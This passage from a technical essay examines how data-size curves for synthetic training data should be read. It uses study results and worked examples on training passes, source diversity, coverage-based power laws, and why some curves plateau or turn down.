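| No fine-tuning | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| 2,500 examples, eight passes, batches of 32 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 20,000 examples, one pass, batches of 32 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| 20,000 examples, eight passes, batches of 256 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |

A data-size curve can hold fixed either the number of passes over the data or the total computation, and both are legitimate. Increasing the training set from 2,500 to 20,000 examples raised the science score by 3.4 points when both students trained for eight passes. It lowered the score by 13.1 points when the student with 20,000 examples trained for only one pass, which kept computation equal. The student trained for eight passes on 20,000 examples scored highest, but it processed eight times as much text as either of the others.

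*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found the same pattern. Training for more passes on fewer distinct examples gave higher scores on reasoning benchmarks than training on more varied data. It also reports that a high score after fine-tuning poorly predicts how much the student will gain from reinforcement learning afterwards, so a size curve measured only after fine-tuning may rank datasets wrongly.

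*On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (2022) measured how much linguistic knowledge a language model's internal layers retain after fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on more data had drifted further from the original model, but they had also received more updates. When every dataset size was given the same number of updates, the differences between sizes mostly disappeared. The paper concluded that the number of updates mattered more than the variety of the examples.

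Training schedules commonly begin with a warm-up, during which the size of each update grows from almost nothing. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) noted in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* that with little data, much of the learning happens during the warm-up, which makes estimates of how long to train unreliable. A run of nine steps may end while its updates are still small.

Ren and colleagues' results suggest that training length affects tests outside mathematics the most. When they trained for one pass over 20,000 examples, they reproduced a well-known disappointing result: mathematics improved a lot, programming and science barely improved, and instruction following got worse. When they continued for eight passes, several of the scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above the starting point. These dips were often deeper than those in mathematics and took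 longer to recover from. A curve built only from short runs could therefore make a student look unable to generalise when it only needed more training.

Using the same number of updates at every size would also distort the curve, because the smallest students would probably memorise their data. The AllSpark Team would have had to show the 100-example student each example almost 290 times to reach 900 updates. It would be better to tune the number of passes separately at each size, using held-out data, and plot the best result for each. A check that needs less compute is to train one more student on 1,000 examples for 29 passes, which also comes to about 900 updates. If that student scored close to 22.8%, the last 8,625 examples would have added little beyond what more passes over the first 1,000 could.

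The number of source documents also grows with the number of questions, since the pipeline wrote at most three questions about each document. If the subsets were random, the first 100 questions came from about 99 different documents and the first 1,000 from about 910. The full pool averaged 2.7 questions per document. So the curve can't separate the effect of extra examples from the effect of extra sources. Guo and colleagues ran that comparison.

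A third possible explanation is that the curve partly reflects how fully the student had learned to reason at greater length. Fine-tuning on the full pool lengthened the student's median reasoning trace on CL-bench from 3,026 tokens to about two and a half times that, close to the length of its teacher's. Plotting trace length at each data size would be an easy way to check this. Ren and colleagues plotted response length against training steps and found that responses grew sharply early on, then shortened as scores recovered.

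#### Curves drawn from a single run

Some data-size curves track a single training run instead of comparing separate runs on different amounts of data. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models on generated questions that require chaining several facts together, and tested them on real questions of this kind every 500 steps. Scores rose steadily with the number of steps, "equivalently, with the number of synthetic training samples", which the paper offers as evidence that synthetic data scales. The gain is valuable because the real questions shared no facts with the training data. But the number of examples rises with the number of steps within a single run, so the curve can't show which of them mattered.

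A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is also a poor substitute for a student trained on less data. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared a model from a complete 20-billion-token pretraining run with a checkpoint taken 20 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run. It fine-tuned both identically and gave each 16 attempts at each of the easiest MATH problems. The model from the complete run solved 17.9% of the problems and the checkpoint solved 11.4%. At 40 billion tokens, the figures were 18.0% and 9.4%. The checkpoints missed the end of the schedule, where updates become small and the model settles. A data-size curve made of checkpoints will therefore have early points that are too low and look steeper than it should.

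### Reading up and reading across

Even when the steps, the sources and the noise are controlled, a single curve shows only that the student did better with more data than with less. To judge whether the synthetic data is good, we need a second curve for some other data, and there are two ways to compare them.

Reading a data-size curve vertically means comparing scores at a fixed training-set size. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, models trained on 10,000 real questions did better on real benchmarks than models trained on 10,000 questions generated by simple rules. Each benchmark's own training questions helped most on that benchmark. The paper's synthetic-data curve also rises steadily, which is compatible with real questions working better at the same size.

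A horizontal reading fixes the score and compares sizes, which gives an exchange rate, such as how many real examples the synthetic set is worth. Geng and colleagues' exchange rate for aircraft was about 33 generated pictures to one retrieved photograph. Qin and colleagues compared their data with OpenMathInstruct-2, another synthetic collection, of 14 million examples, which grew out of questions from MATH and the easier GSM8K. These are scores for students with 8 billion parameters:

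| Test | OpenMathInstruct-2, 14M examples | SynthLLM, 3.2M examples | SynthLLM, 7.4M examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.1 | 88.4 | 92.1 |
| MATH | 67.5 | 66.1 | 71.3 |
| Olympiad problems | 27.7 | 30.2 | 33.0 |
| College mathematics | 39.2 | 44.3 | 45.3 |

Drawing a line between the two SynthLLM sizes suggests that about 4 million of its examples would match the rival dataset's 14 million on MATH, and about 6 million would match them on GSM8K. On the olympiad and college problems, 3.2 million already did better. SynthLLM therefore needs the most examples on MATH and GSM8K, the two tests whose questions served as seeds for the rival dataset. The slope of the SynthLLM curve also differs between tests. Going from 3.2 to 7.4 million examples added 5.2 points on MATH but only 1.0 on college mathematics.

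Qin and colleagues used the competing student model as released, so the two students differ in training recipe as well as data. Both datasets are also synthetic, so the results can't show how either would compare with human-written problems.

Horizontal readings also magnify noise because the curves are so flat. At the top of the AllSpark curve, one percentage point corresponds to a factor of about 2.4 in dataset size. If 1,000 human-written examples had brought the same student to 21.2%, matching that accuracy would take roughly 2,400 generated examples. An error of one point in either direction would change that estimate to 1,000 or 5,700. Each human example could then be worth between one and six generated ones, a range too wide to be very useful.

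The AllSpark Team had no human-written dataset for a second curve, understandably, since they built the pipeline to avoid the cost of human annotation. Their curve therefore supports neither reading.

### Draw the curve for both tests

A rising curve shows that the student is learning something, which could be a general skill or the quirks of the pipeline that generated the data. Either can raise scores on a test made by the same pipeline, so a curve on that test can't show that the student generalises beyond the pipeline, however far it rises. A useful figure would plot the same students' scores on both this test and one made outside the pipeline.

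Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on between 50,000 and 400,000 mathematics problems, making one pass over each dataset. The problems were variations on questions from GSM8K and MATH, with answers written by another model. The score on GSM8K and MATH test questions rose with every increase in data. On tests of code, logic puzzles, tables and common sense, it fluctuated and sometimes fell as the dataset grew. When they held the data at 100,000 problems and varied the number of passes, mathematics scores improved until about eight passes, while scores on the other tests peaked at two to four.

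Part of the reason may be that their model was small and weak. After fine-tuning on 100,000 problems, it solved about 13% of the mathematics questions. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen models of four sizes on the same data. The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse, even on mathematics.

Performance in the training domain and on other tasks can also rise together. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, fine-tuned a student on sampled solutions to its training questions. When they raised the number of correct solutions per question to match a reinforcement-learning run, general reasoning improved substantially, to slightly below the level of the reinforcement-learning student. Adding the incorrect solutions helped further, perhaps because many of them contain sound intermediate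 steps. So the gains from more data sometimes carry over to other tasks and sometimes don't, and the in-domain curve would rise in both cases.

Here are two invented curves for the museum student, each from a different test. One test has 1,000 new questions from the same pipeline about documents the student hasn't seen. The other has 1,000 real emails from school staff, and the people who run the lending desk mark the replies.

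| Training examples | New pipeline questions (% correct) | Real emails (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 30 |
| 100 | 44 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 71 | 38 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 37 |

Up to 1,000 examples, both scores rise. The student is learning to find the relevant rule and apply it, which is useful anywhere. From there to 100,000 examples, it gains 22 points on the pipeline's questions and nothing on the emails. (The drop from 38 to 37 is within the noise, as the standard error is about 1.5 points.)

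The pipeline's filter would explain this. It keeps a question only if the generator can answer it well from the document, so every training question supplies all the facts it needs. The school secretary's email leaves out the dates, so the right reply is to ask when the map was due and when it came back. The student model has never seen an example where asking for missing facts was the right answer, and the 100,000th example is no more likely to be one than the first. With more data, it gets better at handling the features that the pipeline's questions share, such as two rules to combine and a category stated outright.

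Someone who saw only the middle column would report a 45-point improvement with no saturation and reasonably recommend generating a million examples. Given both columns, it makes more sense to stop at around 1,000 examples and spend the rest of the money on examples with missing information or on collecting some real emails. The gap between the columns doesn't mean that training did harm, because the student still answers more emails than it did at the start.

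The AllSpark curve uses a test that other people wrote, CL-bench, so its climb is better evidence than a climb on a test made by the same pipeline as the training data. However, the team chose documents to match CL-bench's categories, and the curve covers only that one test. The student trained on the full pool also improved at abstract grid puzzles, which look nothing like the training data. The team could give the same puzzles to the students trained on the four smaller subsets with little extra compute, since those students are already trained. If the puzzle gain was already there at 100 examples, after nine updates, the student is very unlikely to have learned to solve puzzles from reading documents, and a change in how it reasons would be the better explanation. If the gain grew along with the CL-bench score, the case for a general skill would be much stronger.

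## Is it more examples that help, or more sources?

The AllSpark Team's curve can't separate the effect of more questions from that of more documents, and anyone planning to enlarge a dataset needs to know which one helps. The museum could generate another thousand questions about its own lending handbook (fixed-source synthesis), or it could collect the handbooks of libraries and theatres and generate a few questions about each (source expansion).

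### Thirty-two answers to the same question

Guo and colleagues isolated fixed-source synthesis by keeping the seed questions and the teacher the same and changing only r, the number of worked answers per question, which they doubled from 1 up to 32. A judge model checked the teacher's answers to each mathematics or physics question against the known answer, and the training set took the first r correct ones, so each larger set contains all the smaller ones.

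The study used two teachers, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and two students, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It tested all four teacher-student pairs in both subjects and trained most students three times, for a total of over 500 training runs.

Scores rose with the number of answers, r, but the gains shrank as r grew. Across the eight combinations of pair and subject, doubling r from 16 to 32 changed the score by 0.85 points on average.

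### Why repeated sampling runs out

Guo and colleagues explain the shape with a model of coverage, in which success on a test depends on many separate features, such as skills, reasoning patterns or answer formats. Each round of generation produces one new answer to every seed question, and each feature has some probability q of appearing in a round. They assume that a student benefits fully from a feature after it appears once, that the benefits add up, and that rounds are independent.

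The probability that a feature is still missing after r rounds is (1 − q)^r. Averaging over all features, weighted by how many marks each is worth on the test, gives the expected score as a share of full marks:

P(r) = 1 − E[(1 − q)^r]

One more round adds

P(r + 1) − P(r) = E[q(1 − q)^r]

No term in this average is negative, so the score never falls. Each term with q between 0 and 1 shrinks as r grows, so the gains get smaller. With unlimited rounds, (1 − q)^r goes to zero for every feature the source can show at all, however rarely. For a feature with q = 0 it stays at 1. The ceiling is therefore

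P_inf = 1 − (the share of marks that depend on features with q = 0)

For the museum, a common feature might be multiplying a daily fee by a number of days, and a rare one might be noticing that an exemption cancels the cap. Asking for a missing date is an absent feature (q = 0), because the pipeline's filter removes such questions. Suppose common features carry 50 of the 100 marks and appear in a round with probability 0.5, rare ones carry 30 marks and appear with probability 0.05, and absent ones carry the other 20.

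| Rounds (r) | Marks from common features | Marks from rare features | Marks from absent features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 26.5 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 2.9 | 0 | 40.4 |
| 4 | 46.9 | 5.6 | 0 | 52.4 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 10.1 | 0 | 59.9 |
| 16 | 50.0 | 16.8 | 0 | 66.8 |
| 32 | 50.0 | 24.2 | 0 | 74.2 |
| Unlimited | 50.0 | 30.0 | 0 | 80.0 |

After about the eighth round, the student gains only from rare features. Between 8 and 32 rounds, the total score rises by about 7 marks each time the number of rounds doubles, which looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Extending that line to 128 rounds would predict a score of about 88, but the true value is just under 80.

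In this model, the probabilities depend on the source and the weights depend on the test. An out-of-distribution test, such as the school secretary's emails, is likely to put more weight on features the pipeline never shows, so its ceiling can be much lower than a familiar test suggests. If absent features carried 50 marks there, common features 30 and rare ones 20, the same student, trained on the same data, would score 46 after 32 rounds and could never score above 50.

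New sources can raise the ceiling. For example, a second set of documents of the same size might show the common and rare features as often as the first, but also include the features absent from the first with probability 0.05 per round. Two rounds, one on each set, then give 41.4 marks, against 40.4 for two rounds on the old set. With 32 rounds, an even split gives 85.4 marks, against 74.2 for the old set alone. New sources barely matter at first and matter a lot later, when more rounds on the old source add little.

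### From coverage to a power law

To get a formula they could fit, Guo and colleagues needed one more assumption, about how many features are very rare. After many rounds, (1 − q)^r is close to e^(−rq), which is near 1 when q is much smaller than 1/r and near 0 when q is much larger. So, apart from the absent features, the features still missing after r rounds are roughly those with q below 1/r.

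Now suppose that the total weight of features with a probability below x is proportional to x^α for small x, so that there is a long tail of ever rarer features. Earlier research by Eric Michaud and others on how often language models need different skills found such long tails. Replacing x with 1/r makes the missing part proportional to r^(−α), and the score becomes

P(r) = P_inf − A r^(−α)

(In full, the researchers take the density of features near q = 0 to be c·q^(α−1). Integrating e^(−rq) against it gives A = cΓ(α), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial.)

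This is the rectified law without its term for the student's prior knowledge. When α is small, the curve approaches its ceiling slowly. With α = 0.2, halving the remaining gap takes 32 times as many answers, and a 32-fold increase is the whole range Guo and colleagues tested. If there were no long tail and every feature were equally likely to appear, the gap would shrink exponentially.

They then tested the formula by fitting it to the scores up to r = 16 and forecasting the score at r = 32. The average error over the eight combinations was 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.54 for a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Assuming no improvement after r = 16 gave an error of 0.85, which rules out a completely flat curve.

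The straight line, which has no ceiling, did almost as well as the formula. The difference of 0.09 points is much smaller than the variation between runs with different random seeds, and the formula's three constants were fitted to five points. The forecast therefore supports a smooth curve with shrinking gains per answer, but it barely identifies where the curve will level off. The example above shows why, since its scores lie close to a straight line up to 32 rounds even though the ceiling is only six marks away.

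As with the AllSpark curve, part of the rise may come from extra training rather than coverage. Every student made eight passes over its data, so a student trained on 32 answers per question received 32 times as many updates as one trained on a single answer per question.

### Matched budgets

Comparing two datasets with the same total number of examples removes this problem, because both students then receive the same number of updates. Guo and colleagues held the total fixed and compared adding real seed questions with adding answers to the existing ones. The two did about equally well when the total was small, but adding questions worked better when it was large.

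They repeated the test on a more varied pool of about 324,000 questions from science, technology, engineering and mathematics. One series of students trained on one answer per question, with a growing number of questions. The other two kept the number of questions fixed at 80,000 or 160,000 and added answers. For the same number of examples, students with more questions always did better, and their lead grew as examples were added. At 320,000 examples, one answer to each of 320,000 questions beat two answers to each of 160,000 and four answers to each of 80,000. The two series with fixed questions had improved only slightly.

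When real questions run out, a model can write more. Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 write new multiple-choice questions based on the old ones, in the same field and at a similar difficulty, without paraphrasing them. Training with the new questions seemed to help when the datasets compared had the same number of answers per question, but gave worse results when they had the same total number of examples.

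The result reverses because the two comparisons count data differently. Suppose a team has 1,000 real questions with eight answers each, and adds 1,000 generated questions, also with eight answers each. The dataset has doubled from 8,000 examples to 16,000, so some improvement is expected. A fair comparison would be with the original 1,000 questions and 16 answers each. In Guo and colleagues' tests, adding answers to the real questions worked better than adding generated questions, which suggests that the student model learned little from the generated questions that it hadn't already learned from the real ones.

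The AllSpark Team could run the same check on their document questions, since most of their documents came with three questions. One student could train on one question from each of the 3,515 documents and another on three questions from each of about 1,170, so both would train on roughly 3,500 examples. If the first student did clearly better on CL-bench, the variety of documents would explain much of the curve, and the team should collect more documents before generating more questions.

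The finding about new real data is similar in image classification. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) studies generators trained only on the classifier's own training photographs, so the generated pictures have no outside source. Adding them consistently improved the classifier, but it always took more generated pictures than new real photographs to get the same gain.

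Comparing datasets with the same number of examples leaves out how much work each example takes to produce. When the generator writes long answers, answering a new question takes about as much compute as writing another answer to an old one, so adding questions is the better use of compute. But the filter can't check answers to a new question until someone supplies the correct one. In a field where questions with known answers are scarce, a few extra answers to each one may still be worth having.

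### Changing the recipe

Many papers propose better ways of generating from the same material. Guo and colleagues tested several against their plain procedure, which sampled answers at a temperature of 1.2. (Temperature controls how varied a model's output is, and near zero it writes almost the same text every time.) These are the scores for the Llama student with DeepSeek-V3.1 as teacher, taking the best value of r for each recipe:

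| Recipe | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, temperature 1.2 | 38.6 | 32.7 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 39.5 | 32.7 |
| Temperature 0.001 | 36.3 | 31.7 |
| Choosing the answers that differ most from each other | 39.2 | 32.8 |
| Asking the teacher to answer in the role of a given person | 36.7 | 31.5 |
| Keeping wrong answers as well as right ones | 38.8 | 32.5 |
| Rewriting wrong answers as an attempt, a check and a correction | 38.8 | 32.4 |

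Standard deviations over three training runs were mostly between 0.4 and 1.1 points, so none of the small gains is convincing. For the Qwen student in mathematics, the recipes scored between 0.99 points below and 0.35 points above plain sampling, averaged over all six values of r. The recipes did change the data as intended. In physics, for example, role-playing made the answers more varied, and dropping the judge raised the share of wrong answers from 3.3% to 43.2%, but neither gave a consistent gain.

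At near-zero temperature, extra answers to the same question should be close to copies, so they add training examples but little variety. The student trained on them still came within 2.3 points of plain sampling in mathematics and 1.0 in physics, so varying the answers seems to help only a little.

Part of the reason may be that many answers from one model can contain few different solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, 480 problems that each have several different solutions, and sampled 512 answers to each. On the Python problems, the answers contained an average of 1.3 to 3.8 distinct solutions, depending on the difficulty level, out of 222 to 355 possible ones. On planning problems about food, they contained five to seven out of at least 16. Doubling the number of samples from 256 to 512 added 0.6 to 0.7 solutions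 on the food problems, at most 0.07 on the harder Python problems, and almost none on the harder mathematical ones. In the coverage model's terms, most of the possible solutions have a q so close to zero that no realistic number of samples would include them. The experiment tested only the generator, so it doesn't show whether a student would have benefited from the missing solutions.

A stronger teacher was the other change that helped. Students of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored higher than students of the Qwen teacher when trained on the same number of examples. The coverage model allows for this by treating the teacher as part of the source, since a stronger teacher can produce features that a weaker one never does. But this result comes from only two teachers, and other studies found that stronger generators often did not produce better data.

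Choosing examples for a particular student may work better than choosing them for variety. The image pipeline in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* reduced the diminishing returns of adding generated pictures by making ones that its classifier found difficult. This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, who selected answers before training and without looking at the student's mistakes. An image generator trained on much of the web can also provide far more new material than a fixed list of exam questions. Targeting a student's weaknesses can make useful rare features more likely to appear, but it can't produce features the generator lacks.

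### Breadth on outside tests

Guo and colleagues tested their student models on questions from the same domains as the seeds. Their results show that new sources help with the same kind of work, but not whether they help elsewhere. Two other studies held the number of examples fixed, varied the number of sources, and used tests that others had built.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (*POSEIDON*, 2026) used a pipeline to turn 7,110 public code repositories into 97,659 training tasks for agents that analyse scientific data. Each task had data, a place to run code and a marking script. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved many of them, and 64,477 records of its successful work became training examples. To test whether more sources help, the researchers drew the examples from between 20% and 100% of the repositories, while keeping the number of examples, their difficulty and the mix of task types constant.

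The student, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, improved overall on all four outside benchmarks as the share of repositories it was trained on grew, with some dips. On two of them, a medical-records test and a bioinformatics test, a student trained on a fifth of the repositories did about as well as the model without this training, or worse. The researchers had removed repositories that matched those used in the benchmarks, so this is better evidence than most that the gains extend beyond the training data.

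The benchmarks are small, however. One has 102 tasks, so a score near 47% has a standard error of about five percentage points, and any single result on the curves is weak evidence. A comparison with an earlier collection, D3-Gym, agrees with the curves. D3-Gym drew on only 239 repositories. Training a 27-billion-parameter student on about 2,150 of its examples lowered the average score from 44.3 to 41.9, while 2,000 examples from POSEIDON raised it to 46.4. The two pipelines also differ in other ways, so the number of repositories may not fully explain the difference.

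POSEIDON derives four kinds of task from each repository: reproducing a whole analysis, carrying out part of one, filling in missing code and correcting an error. Zhang and colleagues report that leaving out any one kind lowered the average score from 63.8 to between 57.6 and 59.1. This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that new kinds of generation from the same source didn't help. But the 63.8 comes from the main model, which trained on all 64,477 examples, and the students trained without one kind of task probably had fewer. If so, part of the drop comes from having less data.

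He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *ReSyn*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write small programs that generate reasoning puzzles and check the answers. One program can produce any number of puzzles, which makes fixed-source synthesis almost free. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on about 16,000 puzzles each time and tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks:

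| Programs | Puzzles from each | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 65.9 |
| 25 | 640 | 71.2 |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9 |
| 400 | 40 | 75.2 |

Using 400 programs was clearly best, but 25 did better than 100, so the choice of programs must matter as well as their number. The test also isn't fully independent of the programs, because He and colleagues got the programs' topics by showing a model one problem from each task in BIG-Bench Hard and asking for keywords. Keywords of one or two words can't leak answers, but they do steer the programs towards the test's topics, and a set of 400 programs is more likely than a set of 25 to include something like each of the benchmark's tasks.

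### When breadth didn't matter

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found almost no effect of breadth. They generated 64,000 answers to mathematics questions with a small Qwen model, spread over anything from 500 questions to 16,000, and kept only the correct ones. These are the students' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Student | Before training | 500 questions, 128 answers each | 4,000 questions, 16 each | 16,000 questions, 4 each |
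|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 28.0 | 27.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 38.9 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 28.8 |

Their other experiments suggest why. Students trained only on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained only on correct ones. Students trained on problems they could already solve improved about as much as students trained on random problems. When the 4-billion-parameter student trained on science questions, its mathematics score rose to 44.6, about the same as after training on mathematics. Yu and colleagues conclude that the students mainly learned to reason step by step at length, using knowledge they already had.

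In the coverage model, that habit would be a feature that almost every example shows, so five hundred questions are plenty and extra sources add nothing. The gain is also out-of-distribution, since the training and test subjects differed, and it came without a wide range of sources.

Guo and colleagues also found little difference at small budgets, and Yu and colleagues probably kept only about half of their 64,000 answers after removing the wrong ones, so the two results are compatible. Most of the models in Yu and colleagues' experiment had little or no earlier training in working through problems, so they had a lot to gain from learning that habit. The students in ReSyn and POSEIDON had already learned to follow instructions, and the larger one could already work as an agent. Once a student has the general habit, further gains may depend on particular skills that appear in only some sources.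 Nobody has tested this directly by taking one student through both stages.

### Databases and tokens

In *PLUREL* (2026), Kothapalli, Ranjan and colleagues varied the number of sources and the amount of training data separately. Their model predicts missing values in relational databases, which are sets of linked tables such as a shop's customers, products and orders. Companies rarely publish their databases, so the researchers wrote a program that generates artificial ones. It draws a random layout of tables, links rows in one table to rows in another, and fills the cells using random cause-and-effect rules. Each database has its own layout and rules, so each counts as a new source.

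They trained a student for every combination of 8 to 1,024 databases and 0.5 to 32 billion tokens, where a token is one table cell, and measured its loss on 100 further synthetic databases. When either the number of databases or the number of tokens grew while the other stayed fixed, the loss first fell and then rose. With few databases and many tokens, the student overfitted. The largest database the program can make has fewer than 4 million cells, so a student that read 32 billion tokens from eight databases saw each cell more than a thousand times on average. With many databases and few tokens, the student underfitted because it saw too little of each database.

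The smooth power laws in the paper come from taking the best result at each size:

L(N) = the lowest loss over all token counts S, for N databases

L(S) = the lowest loss over all database counts N, for S tokens

The fitted curves made reasonable predictions at twice the sizes used for fitting. But they describe what happens when a developer also adjusts the other quantity. If a team kept 32 databases and only generated more tokens, its results would depart from the L(S) curve and eventually get worse.

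The 100 test databases come from the same program, so results on them don't show how well the student does on real ones. The researchers also tested it on 18 prediction tasks from six real databases in the RelBench collection. With 8, 16 or 32 synthetic databases, more tokens tended to make the student worse on the real ones. With hundreds of synthetic databases, more tokens helped until the gains levelled off.

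To compare synthetic databases with real ones as training sources, they also trained students on five of the six real databases and tested them on the sixth, holding out each one in turn. The classification scores below are AUROC percentages, where 50 is equivalent to guessing. The regression scores are the percentage of the variation in a numerical outcome that the student explains.

| Training databases | Classification (10 tasks) | Regression (8 tasks) |
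|---|---|---|
| 1,024 synthetic | 68.5 | 15.2 |
| 5 real | 69.2 | 22.6 |
| 1,024 synthetic, then 5 real | 70.4 | 25.7 |

Training on five real databases worked as well as training on a thousand synthetic ones for classification, and much better for regression. The synthetic databases contain no text and their columns have no meaningful names, so the student can't learn from them what a column called "price" is likely to hold, however many it trains on.

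## Why do some curves flatten early or turn down?

Guo and colleagues' coverage model predicts a curve that never falls and levels off only when the training data already cover most of what the source can produce. Some measured curves level off much sooner, and a few turn down. The model assumes that the training answers are correct, that each new batch is as good as the last, that the student can use everything in the data, and that the generator stays the same. When one of these assumptions fails, extra data can be useless or harmful.

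### Labels with the same mistake every time

Using a large language model to label training texts for a smaller model costs less than paying people to do it. Lu and Smith (2025) tested this approach in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*. They used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to label training texts for four tasks. They then trained RoBERTa, a small BERT-type text model, on those labels and compared the results with models trained on human labels.

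Each cell below gives accuracy, then macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a category's texts the student finds with how often it is right when it picks that category. Macro-F1 averages this over categories with equal weight, so failing on a rare category lowers the score as much as failing on a common one.

| Task | Human labels | Labels by the 3B model | Labels by the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 93.8 / 93.8 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 93.0 / 92.9 |
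| Product categories | 96.3 / 96.2 | 66.1 / 66.6 | 92.7 / 92.9 |
| Political stance in manifestos | 83.6 / 79.4 | 66.0 / 41.9 | 71.5 / 60.6 |
| Hate speech and offensive tweets | 91.1 / 75.2 | 86.9 / 65.2 | 83.9 / 56.5 |

On the last two tasks, where some categories are much rarer than others, macro-F1 fell further than accuracy. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that the labelling model and its student both did badly on the rarer categories. Students trained on model labels were also less consistent with each other. On the manifestos, five students trained on human labels agreed on 82% of the test texts, but five trained on the 7B model's labels agreed on 30%.

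Students trained on generated labels also stopped improving at smaller data sizes. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the student's expected error in two:

error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. P stands for the correct labels, P_S for the labels the large model gives, and P̂ for what the student learns. More data brings the student closer to the large model, which shrinks the second term. The first term doesn't depend on dataset size.

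Suppose the museum's generator always applies the cap to category A objects, which are exempt, and that this makes its answer wrong in 5% of real cases. The student copies this mistake and also makes others, in 10% of cases after 1,000 examples, 3% after 10,000 and 1% after 100,000. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 examples would cut its errors by two-thirds with correct training answers (from 3% to 1%), but by only a quarter with the generator's answers (from 8% to 6%). Random mistakes would do less damage. If the generator missed the exemption in a random one in five answers about category A, most of those answers would still be right, and a student with enough examples could learn the rule.

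Lu and Smith's own evidence for the plateau is limited because they trained on at most 5,000 examples. The longer curve in their paper comes from an earlier study by Bálint Csanády and colleagues.

They also tried two repairs. The first was to replace the labels the 7B model was least sure about with human ones. This barely helped, which suggests that the model was confident in many of its damaging mistakes. The second was to ask for each label several times, with different examples in the prompt, and to use a human label wherever the answers disagreed. This recovered between 68% and 84% of the lost accuracy on the three harder tasks, though part of that gain comes from having more human labels.

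Wrong answers don't always cause a plateau. Guo and colleagues' student models did about as well when wrong answers weren't filtered out. A worked answer can be useful even if its result is wrong, but a wrong category label contains nothing else to learn from. Plateaus caused by wrong answers are therefore most likely when the target output is short.

### Examples in ranked order

A curve can also turn down because of the order in which researchers add examples. In *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?*, Feng, Long and colleagues (2026) trained student models to recognise 103 rare genetic conditions from children's faces. The researchers had only 456 real photographs, which some of them had collected for an earlier benchmark, *RDFace* (2026). For that benchmark, they had also adapted an image generator to the few training photographs of each condition and used it to make 100 faces per condition,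 10,300 in all.

They ranked these faces by measuring the distances between five points: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. A face ranked high if its proportions resembled the average for real patients with the condition. The students trained only on generated faces, starting with the 2,000 highest-ranked and adding 2,000 at a time. The test set was about 114 real photographs, on which guessing would be right about 1% of the time. These are the percentages correct for three of the six students and the average of all six:

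| Training images | DenseNet | FaceNet | CLIP | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 15.9 | 9.9 | 3.1 | 10.3 |
| Top 2,000 generated | 7.8 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Top 4,000 | 8.9 | 12.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Top 6,000 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| Top 8,000 | 11.5 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| Top 10,000 | 4.4 | 9.7 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

Four students peaked at 8,000 faces and two at 6,000. Each test photograph counts for 0.9 points, so the difference between those two sizes is mostly noise. The fall at 10,000 is probably real, because all six students got worse, and they also got worse when allowed 5, 10 or 30 guesses.

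The largest set contains all the faces in the one before it, plus 2,000 that ranked lower. Feng and colleagues suggest that the extra faces were redundant or of poor quality, and that the ranking may be the cause. Redundant faces would flatten the curve but shouldn't cut accuracy by more than two-fifths. Poor faces might, because a generated face that doesn't show the features of its condition is in effect mislabelled.

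The benchmark paper contains a clearer case of this. Its researchers also used a second generator, which made faces without being given a condition, and labelled each face with the condition whose average proportions it matched best. Two doctors judged samples from both generators, and both found 62% of the first generator's faces plausible for their condition, but only 2% of the second's. Adding 1,000 of the second generator's faces to the real photographs lowered DenseNet's accuracy from 15.9% to 13.3%, and adding more lowered it further. Adding faces from the first generator raised it to 17.5% with 1,000 and 21.1% with 6,000.

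A curve built from a ranking therefore depends on both the ranking and the amount of data. If the researchers had shuffled the 10,300 images first, every training set would have contained the same mixture of good and bad faces. The curve would still have ended near 5.9%, because its last set would also have held 97% of the pool, but it probably would not have peaked at 8,000.

The peak is evidence that the ranking is good at finding the worst fifth of this pool, but it is only weak evidence of how many faces a student needs. If the pool were twice as large, the worst fifth would begin at about 16,000 faces, and the peak would probably move there too.

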